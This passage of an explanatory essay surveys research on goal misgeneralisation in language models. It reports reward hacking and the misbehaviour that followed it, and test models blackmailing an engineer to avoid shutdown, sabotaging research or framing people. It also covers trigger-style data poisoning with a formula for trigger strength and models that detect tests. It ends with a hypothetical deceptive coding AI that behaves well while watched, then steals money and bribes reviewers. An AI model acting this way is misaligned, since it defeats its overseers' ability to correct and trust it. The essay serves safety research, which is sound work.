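Some models could still solve the problems. In one case, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters correctly worked out that one juice box cost $2 more than another, which was option D, and then answered A. According to an AI judge, this model reached the right answer in its reasoning but chose a wrong option on 66% of the test questions. A stricter check, which looked for the correct number in the reasoning, put the figure at 19%. This is a fairly pure form of goal misgeneralisation. However, the larger Qwen2.5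 models mostly avoided the shortcut, while the accuracy of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters fell from 82% to 31%.

Shuffling the answers from the start generally prevented the problem, but shuffling them later was less reliable. When Mishra and colleagues gave the always-A models 200 more training steps with shuffled answers, some recovered and others kept some of their bias towards A. In two of its runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model still chose A on about 84% of questions in a small general-knowledge test. The researchers also asked this model to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. Before the extra training, it chose killing 84% of the time when that was option A and never when it was option B. After the extra training, it still chose killing 70% of the time when that was option A.

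This is stronger evidence than Brown and Young's maze experiments that early habits can persist. Their agents lost nothing by keeping an old preference, whereas a model that always chooses A gets only about a quarter of the shuffled questions right. Still, the correction lasted only 200 steps. The researchers also tried only two kinds of training set, one with every answer at A and one fully shuffled, so they didn't test whether a small share of varied examples would help, as it did in CoinRun, where moving the coin in 2% of levels removed most failures.

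### Safe in chat, unsafe with tools

A developer can shuffle answer positions with a line of code, but it is harder to make training data cover both chat and *agentic tasks*, in which a language model acts through tools over several steps. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models that fully comply with safety rules in text-only settings may behave in high-risk ways once they have tools, even if the prompts and rules stay the same.

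MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar gap in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in its prompt or in training documents, and then trained it on tasks where cheating earned reward. Models that learned to cheat also began to misbehave in unrelated tests. The researchers then gave them ordinary safety training, using human preferences and chat-like prompts. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), this eliminated misbehaviour in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original misbehaviour remained in agentic tests.

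MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that more diverse safety training helped. The more closely the added prompts resembled the agentic tests, the weaker this evidence of generalisation is, because the model may have learned only to pass those tests.

The original problem may also vary between models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. Their models usually learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour that followed was inconsistent.

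### Training on the test, or on something else

Anthropic later compared training data that resembled its tests with data that did not. In 2025, its researchers had found that models from several companies, including its own Claude models, sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of chats without tools. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to prevent such actions, mostly using Claude Sonnet 4. The main tests gave the model opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. On average, it did so 22% of the time.

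They first generated tens of thousands of scenarios much like the tests. Training on about 10,000 of the resulting transcripts in which the model did not take the bait reduced the rate to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions, such as to be transparent and to respect established rules, and removed the instructions before training. The model still refused the bait in these responses, but it more often explained the values behind its decision. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of data reduced it to about 1%.

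The researchers also tried a quite different dataset, called "difficult advice", in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking norms or evading oversight. The model only gives advice and has no tools. Even so, 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this data produced the same gain as about 85 million tokens of test-like data.

| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Misaligned actions in the tests |
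|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, bait refused (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, values explained (about 29 million) | about 3% |
| Test-like scenarios, values explained (about 85 million) | about 1% |
| Advice on dilemmas (3 million) | about 1% |
| Advice on dilemmas, without the final rewriting | 19% |

Training on the advice data also led to better results on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. This matters more than the tie on the original tests, because a test that resembles the training scenarios can't show how the model behaves elsewhere. For example, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two models also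 differ in other ways.

### Was it variety or quality?

The advice data differed from the test-like data in several ways at once, including who faced the dilemma and how the researchers produced the answers, so the advice result doesn't prove that variety works. In the last step, a Claude model rewrote each answer to better fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document setting out the values it wants Claude to have. Without this step, training on the new situations left the misalignment rate at 19%, barely lower than with no extra training.

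The test-like data showed the same thing. The scenarios were similar in the 15% and 3% versions, and the model refused the bait in both, so most of the difference came from how it explained its refusals. A game can automatically score behaviour after the coin is moved, but someone has to decide what counts as a good answer to an ethical dilemma. Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting responses with the model Anthropic used to predict human preferences, but this worked even worse than the version that left the rate at 15%. They think the preference model was poor at identifying appropriate behaviour in these situations.

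A separate experiment came closer to isolating the effect of variety. The researchers started with safety training in which users made harmful requests in simple chats. They left the users' messages unchanged but added tool descriptions and more varied, complex system prompts (background instructions that a model receives before the user's message). The tools were never useful for the request, and the model never had to act on its own. The model still improved faster on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests after the researchers added these altered chats to the training mix, an effect they call "small but significant".

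Adding tools to the safety training data, even unused ones, may have helped by breaking a correlation. If safety training never mentions tools, "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests when there are no tools" earn the same reward. In examples with tools, only the first rule leads to the right answer. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not establish it.

*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) suggests that safe behaviour is unusually hard to carry over to new tasks. In experiments with simulated drones and a language model that handled customer records, agents learned to imitate safe and unsafe teachers about equally well on the training tasks. On new tasks, the safe teacher's behaviour was considerably harder to reproduce, because what counts as safe depends on the task in complicated ways. More training on a limited set of tasks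 may therefore not be enough to make agents behave safely on new ones.

A later post on Anthropic's research blog also reports new kinds of concerning behaviour, found in a broad search of simulated deployments after the company had made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

### Why these cases are only partly goal misgeneralisation

A failure counts as goal misgeneralisation only if the training feedback was correct. In the experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues, the misbehaviour began with faulty feedback, because the programming tasks rewarded cheating. The later safety training is closer to goal misgeneralisation. It rewarded good behaviour only in chats, and the models went on misbehaving in agentic tasks.

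Kutasov and colleagues considered whether Claude's later training had accidentally encouraged blackmail and concluded that it mostly had not. They think the safety training left a gap, so the model fell back on habits from *pretraining*, the initial stage in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text. That text includes many stories about AI systems that behave badly, and a dramatic test scenario can resemble the opening of such a story.

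Two results support this explanation. In a test involving sabotage of cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. When the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

On this account, the model picked up the tendency to blackmail before safety training, and the safety training did not cover the situations where that tendency mattered. Blackmail would then not be a proxy goal that safety training had rewarded by mistake, as in goal misgeneralisation. Broader data can help with both problems, but here it has to replace an old habit in situations that safety training missed, rather than separate two goals that earn the same reward.

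### When added data creates a trigger

Developers combine many datasets in the later stages of a language model's training, and the variety of the whole collection can hide how similar the examples within each dataset are. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi et al., 2026) studied Tülu 3, an open model with public training data. About 250 of the model's roughly 940,000 training examples taught it to reject false claims about inventions. For example, if asked when James Watt invented the airplane, it should reply that he did not. But the model also learned to reject true claims in the same format, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

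The remedy was similar to moving the coin in CoinRun. The researchers trained models with different numbers of true and false invention questions. The mistake became less common when they either added true questions with correct answers or removed some of the false ones, and the models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. The other 940,000 or so examples had not prevented the mistake, just as training on thousands of new CoinRun layouts had not taught agents to look for the coin.

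Adding good examples that do not break the correlation can make a fault harder to find. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of ordinary helpful chats and programming answers with hidden security flaws. Training on the flawed code alone makes such models misbehave in many unrelated conversations. With the chats mixed in, the models gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard test questions, even when 90% of the data was flawed code. But a model trained on only 20% flawed code gave misaligned answers 22% of the time when asked to format its answers like code.

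The chats taught the model to behave well in chats, but they included no examples of good behaviour in a coding format. Adding good code would have tested the correlation more directly, though the researchers did not try it in this experiment.

Adding data can even create a problem. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When they trained another copy on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, it answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never if it did not.

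The explanation they propose is that, in the first 5,000 lists, the name and the task always appear together. Training could link German to either, and it favours the task, which is no use in an ordinary conversation. The added lists contain the same task without the name or the hidden influence of the German instruction, so they shift the link to the name. The researchers capture this in a simple formula for the share of the trait that appears when a prompt contains the trigger:

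L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p is the number of "poisoned" examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q is how closely the clean data matches the task, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same task). The constants a and c reflect how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With 5,000 poisoned examples and the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is about 0.03 without clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to about 0.76, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

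The same thing happened with harmful behaviour, but the effect was smaller. Clarke and colleagues trained the model on examples of cheating, each with a prompt that told it to care only about passing the grading script. With that prompt, 6.7% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When honest answers under a normal prompt made up 80% of the training set, the rate with the cheating prompt rose to 15.7%, while the rate with the normal prompt stayed at about 4.5%.

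These experiments used deliberately bad examples, so they are not cases of goal misgeneralisation. The clean lists separated two features that had always occurred together, as a distinguishing situation does. But the data linked the bad behaviour to one of those features, and separating them made that link easier to learn. A developer who tested only the poisoned examples would have found almost nothing wrong.

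### A model that behaves well on purpose

In all these cases, a designer could at least see the fault by testing the system in the right situation. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical system for which that might not be true. They compare two very knowledgeable AI systems, one that does its task as its designers intended and a *deceptive model* that has an undesired goal but knows that people may shut it down if it behaves badly. Both behave identically throughout training, so even a perfect reward can't determine which of them training will produce.

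Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI system that writes software. Its designers want useful code, but its goal is to get people to click the "merge" button that accepts its work. At first, the best way to do that is to write useful code. Once the system understands that people are monitoring it, it keeps writing useful code until it is confident that it can steal money unnoticed and bribe people to click. Shah and colleagues consider this particular story quite implausible, but they know of no technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

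Training may never put a deceptive model in a situation where pursuing the wrong goal lowers its score. Whatever designers add, such as a new tool, a misleading partner or a pandemic, the model can still serve its goal best by behaving well while they are watching. A search for high-regret situations would also fail, because the model's regret would be low in every situation the search tried. Designers need to correct what the model does when it could misbehave without consequences, but they can do that only if they are in fact watching.

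Developers could try to build a training situation that the model mistakes for real use. But *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) cites extensive evidence that leading models can tell artificial tests from real use. The researchers also built small models to show how behaviour outside training can escape correction. One model had learned 20 patterns of behaviour, each of which answered questions under three of six labels and refused the rest. The questions were the same under every label. When the researchers rewarded correct answers under labels A, D and F, accuracy rose to about 60% under those labels and fell to zero under B, C and E.

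In another version, the labels were years. Training on questions marked 2025, and then on questions marked 2026, improved the model's answers for each of those years, but the model still refused every question marked 2027. Even regular retraining on recent tasks might therefore fail to change how a model behaves in the future. Barzdukas and colleagues designed their models to fail in this way, so the results show that such failures are possible but not that they are likely.

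Shah and colleagues respond to the objection that no method can guarantee good behaviour in every possible situation. They argue that the worst failures probably involve deception, and that a deceptive model must in some sense "know" its designers would object to what it is doing, or it would have no reason to hide it. Interpretability tools might find that knowledge in the model's internal computation. Other AI models might also reveal it, for example in a debate that rewards each side for exposing flaws in the other's actions. Using another model should work best when it shares the first model's weights or internal activity, because it then has access to the same knowledge.

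Neither method requires designers to anticipate the situation in which the model would misbehave. But if they use interpretability tools to decide which models to keep, they may end up with a model that can deceive the tools as well.
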